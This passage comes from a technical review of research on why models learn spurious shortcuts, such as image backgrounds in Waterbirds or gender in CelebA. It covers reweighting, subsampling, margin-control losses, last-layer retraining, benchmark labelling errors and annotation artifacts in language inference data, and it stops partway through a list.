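If memorisation allows a shortcut to persist, model size should matter, because larger models can memorise more. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this on CelebA and Waterbirds in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They used *reweighting*, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training data, so every group has equal total influence. To vary model size on CelebA, they changed the width of a ResNet. On Waterbirds, they trained logistic regression on random combinations of a pretrained network's outputs and changed the number of combinations.

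| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Networks that fit every training example | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random combinations | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Models that fit every training example | 0% | 42.4% at best |

On both datasets, average test error fell as model size increased. Larger models had higher worst-group error only when trained with reweighting. Under ordinary ERM, worst-group error was high at every size, above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds. Larger models therefore lost the benefit of reweighting, but even small models relied on the shortcut under ordinary ERM.

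Reweighting helps a small model because the model cannot fit every example, so the weights influence which errors it makes. A model that can fit every example can bring the loss on each one close to zero, whatever the weights. For logistic regression on separable data, long training leads to the same maximum-margin classifier with or without reweighting.

Sagawa and colleagues then built a simulation with 3,000 training examples, 90% of them in the majority group. Each input had 100 core coordinates, each equal to the label plus noise of variance 100, and 100 shortcut coordinates with noise of variance 1. Worst-group error was lowest in a small model, at 28.5%, and levelled off at about 55% in large ones. When they removed the signal from the shortcut coordinates, a large model did best.

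Larger models did worse only when the minority group was small enough and the shortcut coordinates were no noisier than the core coordinates. When the groups were equal in size, large models outperformed all the small ones.

Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favours the solution that memorises the fewest examples. In their simulation, a model that uses the shortcut has to memorise the 300 minority examples, while one that uses the core feature has to memorise around 476 examples where noise makes that feature misleading. This is because the average of the 100 core coordinates has the wrong sign about 16% of the time. If the groups were equal in size, a model using the shortcut would have to memorise 1,500 examples, so using the core feature would require less memorisation.

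They make this precise for a linear classifier with many noise features, where memorising an example requires extra weight. Leaving out constant factors, the squared size of the weights is

using the shortcut: at most 1 + (minority examples) / (noise variance)

using the core feature: at least (all examples) / (noise variance)

The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights, so it uses the shortcut when the minority is small enough. Their theorem shows that its worst-group error is at least two thirds once there are enough noise features. The theorem assumes extreme conditions, with a variance of at least 1 in the core feature's noise and a nearly noiseless shortcut. The minority must also have at least 100 examples but make up no more than one in 2,001, so the training set needs at least 200,100 examples. Without noise features, reweighted training has a worst-group error below 25%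 in a comparable setting.

This account also explains why discarding data can work better than reweighting it. Sagawa and colleagues removed examples at random until every group was the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA. A large network trained on this subset had about the same average error as the best reweighted network, but its worst-group error was 15.1% rather than 25.6%. Removing majority examples reduces the number of examples that a model using the core feature would have to memorise, while reweighting leaves that number unchanged.

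The 2020 results suggested a choice between using a large model and training on the full dataset, but later methods weakened that conclusion. By 2024, a method by Bayat and colleagues, described below, had achieved a worst-group error of 9.5% on CelebA without discarding the majority examples.

### Fitting every example can rule out invariance

The theorem above concerns the maximum-margin classifier, so a different algorithm that fits every training example might still avoid the shortcut. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that in some settings none can. Their inputs have the form

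x = y · μ_c + y · θ · μ_s + noise

Here μ_c is the direction of the stable feature, and the perpendicular direction μ_s is that of the shortcut. The number θ, between −1 and 1, sets the shortcut's strength and sign in each environment. The learner receives data from two environments, with each example labelled by environment. In the first environment, θ is 1. *Robust error* is the classifier's highest error over all possible values of θ, so a classifier with a low robust error must give almost no weight to μ_s.

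The theorem allows any sample size above 65 in each environment and any positive margin up to a limit. For each such choice, there is a setting with more dimensions than training examples in which three statements hold, each with a probability of at least 99%:

1. A two-stage algorithm that need not fit every example has a robust error below any chosen target.
2. A simple average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, classifies every training example correctly with the required margin.
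3. Any learning rule that achieves this margin on every training example has a robust error of at least 50%.

The third statement treats μ_c and μ_s as random directions, so that no rule can have the answer built in. Classifiers whose weights point along μ_c fit the data and ignore the shortcut, but the training data are not enough to distinguish them reliably from the many other classifiers that fit equally well.

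The proof relies on the number of dimensions being very large. A learner can then find the signal directions only through the training examples, so the useful part of its weights is a combination of those examples. To give every example in the first environment a margin, the combination must include enough of that environment's examples. Each of them contains μ_s, so fitting them one by one also adds the shortcut to the weights.

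The theorem generally requires the shortcut's signal to be sufficiently stronger than the core signal. If the two environments are the same size, it also requires θ in the second environment to be above about −0.01, so the shortcut can be absent there but not clearly reversed. If the second environment is far smaller than the first, θ can take any value.

The two-stage algorithm first splits the data from each environment in half. It then works as follows:

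1. On the first half, it computes a separate classifier for each environment by averaging the inputs multiplied by their labels.
2. On the second half, it looks for the best weighted combination of these two classifiers, subject to the constraint that examples with label +1 receive the same average output in both environments.

Suppose θ is 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. Apart from noise, the two classifiers are μ_c + μ_s and μ_c + 0.5μ_s. To satisfy the constraint, the algorithm subtracts half of the first classifier from the second, which leaves 0.5μ_c and no shortcut. The second stage adjusts only two numbers, so it cannot memorise the examples. The guarantee requires the values of θ to differ by more than 0.1.

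In simulations, Wald and colleagues trained several methods on 800 examples from one environment and 100 from another. Invariant risk minimisation and similar methods did better than ERM when the inputs had few dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, these methods began to fit every training example and lost this advantage, while the two-stage algorithm remained robust.

On Waterbirds, Wald and colleagues also tested a penalty meant to equalise how often a model misses waterbirds on the two backgrounds. The penalty stopped working once the model could fit the training set. A two-stage version of the method reduced the gap in miss rates by 20% on average, at all model sizes.

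### Does the training distribution already favour the shortcut?

One objection to these theorems is that the failures could come from the data, with memorisation playing little part. In the settings of Sagawa and colleagues and of Wald and colleagues, the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training distribution also uses the shortcut.

The objection largely holds for ERM in Sagawa and colleagues' simulation. The shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time, and its noise is negligible once averaged over 100 coordinates, while the core feature alone is right 84% of the time. The best predictor for the training distribution combines the two, and it would be wrong on about 2% of the majority group and 54% of the minority. Because a model has to memorise the examples a feature gets wrong, the preference for memorising fewer examples selects the same feature here as a preference for accuracy would.

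Reweighting changes the training objective so that all groups count equally. The shortcut then no longer predicts the label, and the best predictor has an error of 16% in every group. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models had about 55%. The training distribution cannot explain this gap, because every model had the same data and the same reweighted objective. Sagawa and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that memorisation can make reweighting fail, but weak evidence that memorisation causes models to rely on shortcuts under standard training.

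In Wald and colleagues' setting, the shortcut can improve accuracy only slightly, because the stable feature's error can be arbitrarily small. Their impossibility result also applies to rules that use information about the environments and are designed to avoid the shortcut. The two-stage algorithm succeeds with the same information, so the Bayes-optimal predictor cannot explain why interpolating rules fail.

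The objection doesn't apply to the comparison by Bayat and colleagues, because the core feature determines the label in both of their training sets. Their comparison also needs a different explanation from Sagawa and colleagues', because a model that used the core feature would have nothing to memorise. The shortcut has an advantage because it is larger, so a classifier can use it to fit the majority with smaller weights. Sagawa and colleagues also note that training might reject an accurate core classifier because it needs larger weights.

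### Regularisation without memorisation

A preference for small weights can make a model rely on a shortcut even when it memorises nothing. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study linear regression where the label depends only on the core feature and random noise. The shortcut correlates with the core feature but adds no information about the label, so the Bayes-optimal predictor does not use it.

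They measure reliance by keeping an example's shortcut, replacing its core feature with an unrelated one, and calculating the covariance between the model's output and the original label. Averaged over label noise, this covariance is zero without regularisation if there is enough data for a unique solution, but it is generally nonzero with a ridge penalty.

A case with two features shows why. Suppose both features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the label equals the core feature plus noise. These weights minimise the expected squared error plus the penalty:

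| Penalty strength | Weight on core feature | Weight on shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The penalty makes one large weight expensive, so it is cheaper to share the weight between two correlated features.

Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty strength with the lowest test loss on the training distribution lies in a range where the model relies on the shortcut and this reliance increases with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty on ordinary validation data would therefore get a model that relies on the shortcut to some extent. The penalty lowers test loss by making the model less sensitive to noise in a limited sample, so this reliance comes from both the sample and the algorithm.

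They also prove that a random-features model, a simplified network whose first layer stays fixed, behaves like linear regression with a penalty whose effective strength depends on how overparameterised the model is. A large model could therefore rely on a shortcut in this way even if its developer adds no explicit penalty.

This result need not conflict with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that strong regularisation improved worst-group error in large reweighted models. In their experiments, the penalty stopped the models from fitting every example, which allowed the group weights to take effect. Bombari and Mondelli's linear regression has no group weights, and regularisation did not fix the unweighted models in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments either.

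### Where a network stores the exceptions

In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for memorisation inside a ResNet trained on Waterbirds. They ranked its channels (groups of units that apply the same filter across an image) by the size of their weights or gradients. They then set one to three of the top channels to zero and measured the change in training accuracy.

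The largest change was 11.96 percentage points in the minority groups and 2.15 points in the majority groups. Replacing the channels with small random values had similar effects.

Accuracy on test images from the minority groups remained relatively stable when training accuracy fell, which supports the view that these channels helped the network memorise particular training images. If minority examples were simply closer to the decision boundary, so that any disturbance changed more of their predicted labels, test accuracy should have fallen too.

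Memorisation accounts for only part of this network's errors, as its accuracy before the changes shows:

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |

Training accuracy is about 12 percentage points higher than test accuracy in each minority group, which fits with some memorisation. But the network misclassified more than half of the training images of landbirds on water. It had not memorised all the exceptions, so the experiment doesn't test what happens at zero training loss.

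You et al. also fine-tuned networks to produce similar representations with and without their top-ranked neurons. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by 16.87 percentage points for the ResNet and by 23.83 points for a small vision transformer. The fine-tuning also used altered copies of the images and a different loss function, so the gains can't be attributed to those neurons alone.

### Training with held-out predictions

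Bayat and colleagues' *memorisation-aware training* uses the fact that a network cannot memorise images it has not seen. They train two networks on random halves of the data, and each predicts labels for the half it did not train on. These held-out predictions tend to follow the shortcut. After calibrating them, the method trains a new network with an adjusted margin:

adjusted margin = margin + log(held-out probability of the correct label / held-out probability of the wrong label)

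If the held-out prediction for a cow on sand is 10% "cow", the adjustment lowers its margin by 2.2. If the prediction for a cow on grass is 90% "cow", the adjustment raises its margin by the same amount. Because the adjustment already includes what the shortcut predicts, the new network gains little by learning the shortcut. Most of the remaining loss comes from the exceptions.

The following results use validation data with group labels to choose the final model, but no group labels in training:

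| Dataset | Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 97.3% | 72.6% |
| Waterbirds | Memorisation-aware training | 90.4% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | ERM | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| CelebA | Memorisation-aware training | 92.4% | 90.5% |

Two other methods in the same comparison reached over 90% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, so the new method is not the best on every dataset.

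Bayat and colleagues also estimated how much each training image affected the network's prediction for that same image. With ERM, this influence was larger for the minority groups on Waterbirds. With the new method, it was smaller overall and similar across groups.

The measurements are consistent with their explanation but don't show that reduced memorisation caused the improvement. The adjusted loss also reduces the benefit of the shortcut and gives the exceptions more influence, which could improve worst-group accuracy and reduce memorisation at the same time. The comparison with and without noise is a better test, because it changes the opportunity to memorise while leaving the loss and the shortcut's correlation unchanged.

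## Experiments that change the data or the algorithm and hold the other fixed

Researchers can separate the causes of shortcut learning by changing either the data or the algorithm and keeping the other the same. Some replace the loss or the architecture and train on the same examples. Others remove or reweight examples and keep the same kind of network and loss.

### A loss that penalises large margins

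Puli and colleagues attribute shortcut learning to a preference for large margins that lets the majority group's margins grow much larger than the minority group's. They replaced cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the margin grows, with losses that fall until the margin reaches a target and then rise. They call this approach *margin control*.

One of these losses is *spectral decoupling*, the penalty on large outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues had derived from their theory of gradient starvation. For an example with margin m,

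loss = log(1 + e^(−m)) + λ · m²

With λ = 0.1, this loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.18. Training therefore raises the margin of an example at 0, where the loss is 0.69, as it would under cross-entropy. An example with a margin of 3 has a loss of 0.95, compared with 0.05 under cross-entropy, and training lowers its margin toward 1.18.

This discourages the shortcut because the shortcut makes margins unequal. In a linear classifier, leaving noise aside,

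majority margin = stable feature's contribution + shortcut's contribution

minority margin = stable feature's contribution − shortcut's contribution

The margins are equal only if the shortcut contributes nothing or the classifier uses noise to even them out. Puli and colleagues prove that the classifier can't use noise this way in their linear task when there are fewer parameters than training examples.

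On that task, standard training was still below 50% test accuracy after 50,000 epochs. With margin control, test accuracy was at or near 100% within 5,000 epochs. The results were similar for a network with one hidden layer. Each comparison used the same training data, so the difference must have come from the loss.

An ordinary penalty on the weights did not have this effect. In a version of the task with 800 input coordinates, a tiny penalty raised test accuracy to about 50%, and larger penalties made it worse than no penalty. Puli and colleagues explain that a penalty on weights, unlike one on outputs, favours the shortcut because the shortcut is ten times as large as the stable feature and so needs less weight.

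There is also some evidence that the shortcut tends to be wrong on examples with small margins. *ProME* (2026) computes margins from class prototypes instead of the network's output, then splits the training examples at the median margin. The shortcut was wrong on 68% of the low-margin half and 1% of the high-margin half.

### Results on photographs and comments

Puli and colleagues then tested margin control on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity, such as a religion.

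They chose each method's settings and stopping point in two ways. One used worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. The other used only class labels and selected the model with the highest accuracy averaged over the classes. The table gives worst-group test accuracy for both, with the group-label result first.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
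| Standard training | 72.8% / 57.5% | 70.8% / 69.1% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% / 53.3% | 71.7% / 71.7% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% / 70.3% | 80.5% / 78.7% | 69.9% / 67.8% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 82.8% / 74.2% | 78.2% / 77.9% | 68.4% / 66.8% |
| Damped loss | 79.4% / 70.8% | 78.6% / 74.8% | 69.6% / 65.6% |
| Mirrored loss | 81.1% / 76.7% | 75.9% / 74.5% | 67.8% / 66.0% |

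The last four methods are margin-control losses. The logarithmic penalty grows more slowly than the squared one. The damped loss shrinks large margins before they enter cross-entropy, and the mirrored loss treats a margin above the target as if it were the same distance below it. Just Train Twice, an earlier method, trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

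All four margin-control losses beat standard training on every dataset, with or without group labels. Their advantage over Just Train Twice was clearest without group labels, when that method did worse than standard training on two of the three datasets.

But each figure is an average of only two training runs. Standard training on CelebA had a standard deviation of 9.4 points when group labels were available, so its two runs differed by at least 13 points.

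The comparison also favours margin control in two ways. First, on the image datasets, Puli and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for standard training, but 96 settings for spectral decoupling, pairing each of those eight combinations with twelve choices of target outputs. Second, the targets differ between classes to prevent the model from neglecting the rarer class. Standard training had no such correction, so part of the improvement may come from handling class imbalance.

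### How much depends on tuning

On CelebA, changing only the learning rate and weight decay moved standard training's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points, and only two of the eight combinations gave more than 60%. Every margin-control loss exceeded 70% with all eight combinations, although Puli and colleagues chose each loss's other settings separately for each combination.

They suggest that a high learning rate and strong weight decay make training too unstable for margins to grow, which has much the same effect as margin control. In their best run, the loss was about 0.4 in both the majority and minority groups, equivalent to a margin of about 0.7 on a typical example. In a run with a lower learning rate, the minority group had a higher loss than the majority group, and worst-group accuracy was 20 points lower than in the best run. This fits their explanation, but the runs also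 differ in other ways, and nobody tested the explanation by adjusting the margins separately.

Better tuning of standard training can remove much of the apparent advantage of margin-control losses. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, including the batch size, and ran each combination five times. With group labels for validation, their standard training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, higher than any of the margin-control losses in the table. It reached 79.7% on CelebA, within a few points of the best margin-control result, and 61.3% on CivilComments, well below the best margin-control result there. The two papers used different optimisers and training lengths, so this comparison is approximate. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the margin-control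 results.

These tuning results weaken the case that standard training needs a new loss. They also support the broader claim that the algorithm matters, because the best and worst runs used the same training images.

### How easily a network can extract a feature

Hermann and colleagues changed the architecture. They distinguished a feature's *predictivity*, the probability that it indicates the correct label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it from the input.

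They generated each example from two numbers, a core feature z_c and a shortcut z_s. Each was normally distributed around a positive value for one class and the corresponding negative value for the other. The distance between these values sets the predictivity, which was 90% for the core feature and lower or equal for the shortcut. They then turned the two numbers into an input with 100 coordinates:

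input = α_s · z_s · w_s + α_c · z_c · w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random unit vectors. The ratio α_s/α_c controls how much more available the shortcut is. Changing this ratio stretches the input along one direction without adding or removing information, so the Bayes-optimal predictor's predictions stay the same.

When the features were equally predictive, trained networks preferred the more available one, and when the shortcut was available enough, they preferred it even though it was less predictive. Shortcut bias, which measures how much more a network relies on the shortcut than is optimal, also increased with the number of layers.

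One experiment tested the role of nonlinearity by training networks with the same initial weights and data but different activation functions. Networks with linear activations were relatively unbiased. The two nonlinear functions tested, ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) and tanh, produced a larger shortcut bias, even in networks with a single hidden layer.

Their theory gives a similar result for very wide networks with one hidden layer. A linear network has no preference based on availability. A ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

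availability × average size of the feature

The average size is about 1.28 for a core feature with 90% predictivity and 1.04 for a shortcut with 85%, so the network is more sensitive to the shortcut when the shortcut is more than about 1.24 times as available as the core feature. The proof approximates the ReLU network and assumes that examples within each class vary little. It also measures sensitivity through derivatives, and the difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative. The theorem therefore shows which feature the network is more sensitive to, but gives little information about how much more.

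Only the activation function changed, so the extra bias in these experiments must come from the architecture or from how gradient descent behaves with it. Gradient descent alone did not produce the extra bias, because the linear networks were also trained with gradient descent. Hermann and colleagues did not compare optimisers, so a different one might remove the bias from nonlinear networks.

Puli and colleagues' linear classifier relied heavily on a shortcut, which is consistent with the result because their data had 298 noise coordinates that the classifier could use to fit the exceptions. Hermann and colleagues' inputs contain only the two features, and because neither is perfect, no linear classifier can fit every example. The best linear classifier can then compensate for a stretched feature by giving it a smaller weight. Nonlinearity is therefore one source of shortcut bias, but a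 linear model can also develop this bias through memorisation.

Hermann and colleagues found the same preference in images. They drew a circle and a square whose colours represented the two features, and trained a ResNet to predict the class. When the circle was larger, the network relied too much on its colour, even when that colour was less predictive than the square's.

On images from Waterbirds, networks were much more sensitive to the correlation between bird and background than the optimal classifier was. Their accuracy on birds with conflicting backgrounds improved when Hermann and colleagues enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. Enlarging a bird may also reveal details that help identify it, so this change may affect predictivity as well as availability, a problem the artificial data don't have.

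### Removing examples and reweighting them

Balancing the groups changes the data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Idrissi and colleagues compared *subsampling*, which discards examples until all groups are the same size, with reweighting, which they did by drawing examples from small groups more often during training.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
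| Standard training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 61.3% |
| Reweighting classes | 82.9% | 86.1% | 67.5% |
| Subsampling classes | 79.9% | 82.4% | 51.2% |
| Reweighting groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampling groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 71.8% |

Balancing the groups improved worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. On Waterbirds, the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 images, so subsampling every group to that size leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images, fewer than 5%. A network trained on this subset did better on its worst group than one trained on all the images. Both networks had the same 56 images of waterbirds on land, so the scarcity of those images cannot fully explain standard training's errors. Both had also already learned general visual features from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Without that pretraining, 224 images might not be enough.

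Reweighting classes without group labels also helped on CivilComments and perhaps on CelebA. This supports the suspicion that some of the gains from margin control came from setting different targets for different classes.

Reweighting and subsampling groups gave similar results here, but theory predicts that they differ after long training. On separable data, reweighting leads a linear classifier to the same maximum-margin solution as standard training, because that solution must give every example a margin of at least one, whatever the example's weight. The exponential loss shows what happens to the weight during training:

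weight × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log(weight)))

A weight of 9 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 2.2 from the example's margin. This matters when margins are around 1 or 2, but less and less as they grow. Subsampling removes some margin requirements altogether, so it can lead to a different classifier.

Idrissi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on data with a shortcut feature, a core feature and 1,200 noise features. The shortcut's correlation with the label was 0.8, and the core feature's was almost perfect. With standard training, the classifier used the shortcut for the majority group and memorised the minority group. With subsampling, it used the core feature. Reweighting also worked at first, but worst-group accuracy declined as training continued. On the real datasets, they chose the best stopping point for each method, which may explain why reweighting did so well there.

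The contrast between the two methods supports the view that both the data and the algorithm contribute to shortcut learning. Removing the imbalance from the data helps, so the imbalance matters. Reweighting also removes the shortcut's advantage from the training objective, but whether the effect lasts depends on how the algorithm behaves once it can fit every example.

### When imbalance helps

Balancing can also prevent a model from learning the stable feature. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even.

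The experiment varied the share of training examples on which the shortcut agreed with the label, while keeping the training set at 16,384 examples. A run counted as successful if at some point the model correctly classified all 2,048 test examples on which the shortcut was wrong. The table gives the share of 30 runs that succeeded.

| Network | Shortcut right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
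| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two attention heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one attention head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two attention heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

The two-layer networks did best when the shortcut was right 90% of the time. Chou and Hoang suggest that these networks' predictions on the majority examples quickly became confident, so those examples contributed almost nothing to later updates, and the minority examples dominated and led the networks to reorganise around the true rule. In the two-layer, two-head networks, the gradient from minority examples at the end of training was on average about 17 times as large as that from majority examples. With balanced data, the two gradients were about equal.

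Majority gradients weaken in the same way in gradient starvation, but the outcome is the opposite. A large relative influence is not enough for success, however. In the one-layer, one-head networks, the minority gradient was about nine times as large, yet none of the 30 runs succeeded.

In the balanced runs, the shortcut was right half the time, so it carried no information about the label. Unlike in the usual failure, the networks did not develop a strong shortcut, but they still failed to learn the rule for the sum. Imbalance may have helped because calculating the sum's parity involves the parity of the largest number, so the shortcut could serve as a first step. A background does not help identify a bird in this way. Chou and Hoang did not test this possibility, and they describe their evidence on the mechanism as correlational.

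Two results limit the finding. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 runs succeeded at 90% agreement, but 15 of those later returned to near-shortcut performance. In a version with three classes, where the shortcut was the remainder of the largest number after division by three, a one-layer network did better than any two-layer one. Chou and Hoang did not test subsampling or reweighting. Their results show that balance is not always best for learning a difficult rule, but they don't contradict the improvements on Waterbirds and CelebA.

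### Features a network learns but does not use

A model that fails on the minority group may never have learned the stable feature, or may have learned it but given it too little weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) separated these possibilities. It treated a trained network as two parts. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer combines those features linearly into a prediction.

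The first experiment trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds, then measured their worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on images of the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background agrees with the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background agrees 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
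| Background always agrees | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background could identify almost all the birds once the background was removed. It must have had useful features for recognising birds, but the background had more influence on its predictions.

These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned features of birds before they were trained on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half was the shortcut, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half was the core feature, which was another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck, depending on the version.

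When the top half always agreed with the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Kirichenko and colleagues then trained a new linear classifier on the output of the final convolutional layer, using a group-balanced set of examples. It reached high accuracy for the digits and the clothing, but not for the cars and trucks. When the top half agreed with the label 95% or 99% of the time, the new classifier came close to the best achievable accuracy in all three versions.

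*Deep feature reweighting*, a remedy for shortcut learning, keeps the earlier layers of a standard network and retrains only the last layer on a small set of examples in which the groups are equally common. It was competitive on standard benchmarks with methods that require much more computation.

For these datasets, the results rule out the explanation that standard training never learns the stable feature, but this doesn't hold in general. The car and truck images are a counterexample, and Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge earlier work in which networks suppressed a predictive feature. Extracting a feature with a new classifier also doesn't show when the network learned it, or why the original last layer gave it so little weight.

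Later work found that retraining the last layer could help even when the new examples were as imbalanced as the training set, which would suggest that the retraining procedure itself corrects the shortcut. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining improved greatly on standard training when the new examples had better group balance than the training set, but gave no improvement when the balance was the same. These results did not support their initial suspicion that fresh examples allow gradient descent to find a better maximum-margin classifier.

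They conclude that the methods that seemed imbalanced had indirectly improved the group balance. For example, balancing the two classes in Waterbirds raises waterbirds on land from about 1.2% to 2.5% of the data, because waterbirds are the rarer class. The retraining step therefore works mainly because it changes the data, although only for one layer.

### Why a successful remedy need not reveal the cause

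If a shortcut needs both a correlation in the data and an algorithm that exploits it, removing either should help. So the success of one fix, whether subsampling to correct the imbalance in the data or changing the algorithm to control the margin, doesn't show that the other factor was harmless.

A remedy can also work for a reason its inventors did not have in mind. The benchmark results for spectral decoupling fit both gradient starvation and Puli and colleagues' account based on uniform margins. Bayat and colleagues attribute the success of memorisation-aware training to reduced memorisation, and spectral decoupling might also reduce memorisation, because a network whose margins can't grow is less likely to keep fitting the exceptions with increasing confidence.

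Hill and colleagues provide some evidence against the explanation that models fail on these benchmarks because training converges to a maximum-margin classifier that uses the shortcut. When they retrained the last layer, it approached the maximum-margin classifier extremely slowly, and the smallest margin in the training data was not closely related to accuracy in each group. In practice, training may stop long before the theorems about unlimited training apply. A weaker version of the explanation, in which gradient descent favours unequal margins during training, is still possible.

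More informative experiments would test cases where the explanations make different predictions. Margin control should not help when the Bayes-optimal predictor follows the shortcut. In Colored MNIST, the colour is right about 65% of the time on training images where it conflicts with the digit. For a flexible model with unlimited data, the output f in favour of the colour that minimises the expected loss under spectral decoupling satisfies

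1 / (1 + e^(−f)) + 2λf = 0.65

The left side is 0.5 when f is zero and increases with f, so the solution is positive for every λ. The penalty makes the model less confident, but the model still predicts from the colour. So if margin control greatly improves accuracy on a large dataset, the training distribution alone is unlikely to explain the original errors.

### Errors in the benchmark labels

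Puli and colleagues' argument about Waterbirds and CelebA depends on the claim that the stable feature determines the label. Both datasets contain labelling errors, so the claim isn't strictly true.

The birds in Waterbirds come from CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) cites an error rate of about 4% in CUB's species labels. Most of these errors are probably between similar species and don't change whether a bird is labeled a landbird or a waterbird.

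Sagawa and colleagues introduced further errors when they grouped the species. According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), their script looked for names such as "tern" anywhere in a species name, so it matched "Western" and labelled the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as waterbirds. Correcting the search lowers the share of waterbirds from about 23% to 21.1%. This suggests that 6% to 10% of the images labelled "waterbird" show landbirds, depending on how the 23% was rounded. *MaskTune* (2022) also reports mislabelled landbirds and notes that some background photographs already contained other birds.

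These errors matter because the background follows the label. A mislabelled landbird usually appears on water, so the background carries information about the error, as colour does in Colored MNIST. Suppose that a fraction q of landbirds have the label "waterbird" at random, and that the background agrees with the label 95% of the time. For a landbird on water, the odds that its label is "waterbird" are

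(q × 0.95) / ((1 − q) × 0.05)

| Landbirds labelled "waterbird" | Probability that a landbird on water has this label |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 2% | 28% |
| 5% | 50% |

The optimal predictor for the training distribution would classify landbirds on water by their background only if more than 5% of landbirds were randomly mislabeled. The known rate of random errors is probably well below this, so these errors can't explain why networks misclassify so many landbirds on water.

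But even a 1% error rate means the bird is not a perfect stable feature. The optimal predictor's confidence in "landbird" would be about 99.9% on land and 84% on water. Its margins would therefore be unequal, so a loss that enforces equal margins would no longer match the training distribution exactly.

Unlike the other errors, those caused by the species names are consistent. Every Western Meadowlark is labelled "waterbird", so a network that recognises the species can predict the label without the background. A network that recognises only the general appearance of landbirds would benefit from using the background on these images.

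Puli and colleagues trained a model on about 5,000 CelebA images with equal group sizes. Its worst-group accuracy was 89%, and many of the images it misclassified showed blond people labeled "not blond". They inspected only misclassified images, so this doesn't give the overall rate of labeling errors.

Labelling errors in CelebA would make gender informative if they depended on gender, for example if annotators labelled men with light hair "not blond" more often than women with the same hair. Random errors would not necessarily do so, since nobody assigned a person's gender to match the hair label. Puli and colleagues single out two errors, a blond man labelled "not blond" and a woman without blond hair labelled "blond". Both are the kind that would make gender useful, but two examples can't establish a pattern. Measuring whether errors depend on gender would require new hair-colour labels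 for a random sample of men and women, from annotators who could see only the hair.

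## Language data and pretrained language models

In many language datasets, people wrote the text as well as the labels, and their writing habits can create shortcuts. A well-studied case is *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets for this task, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

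Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It was right on 67% of SNLI's test examples, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses seem to have followed simple strategies, such as negating the premise to write a contradiction. The word "cat" also indicated contradiction, probably because many of the premises described photographs of dogs.

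Language researchers disagree about which of these correlations are faults in the data, and about whether removing them would help.

### The case against single-word correlations

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious if the task is to understand language. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Context can change what any word contributes to a text. A film review can contain "amazing" and still be negative, because of negation, sarcasm or metaphor.
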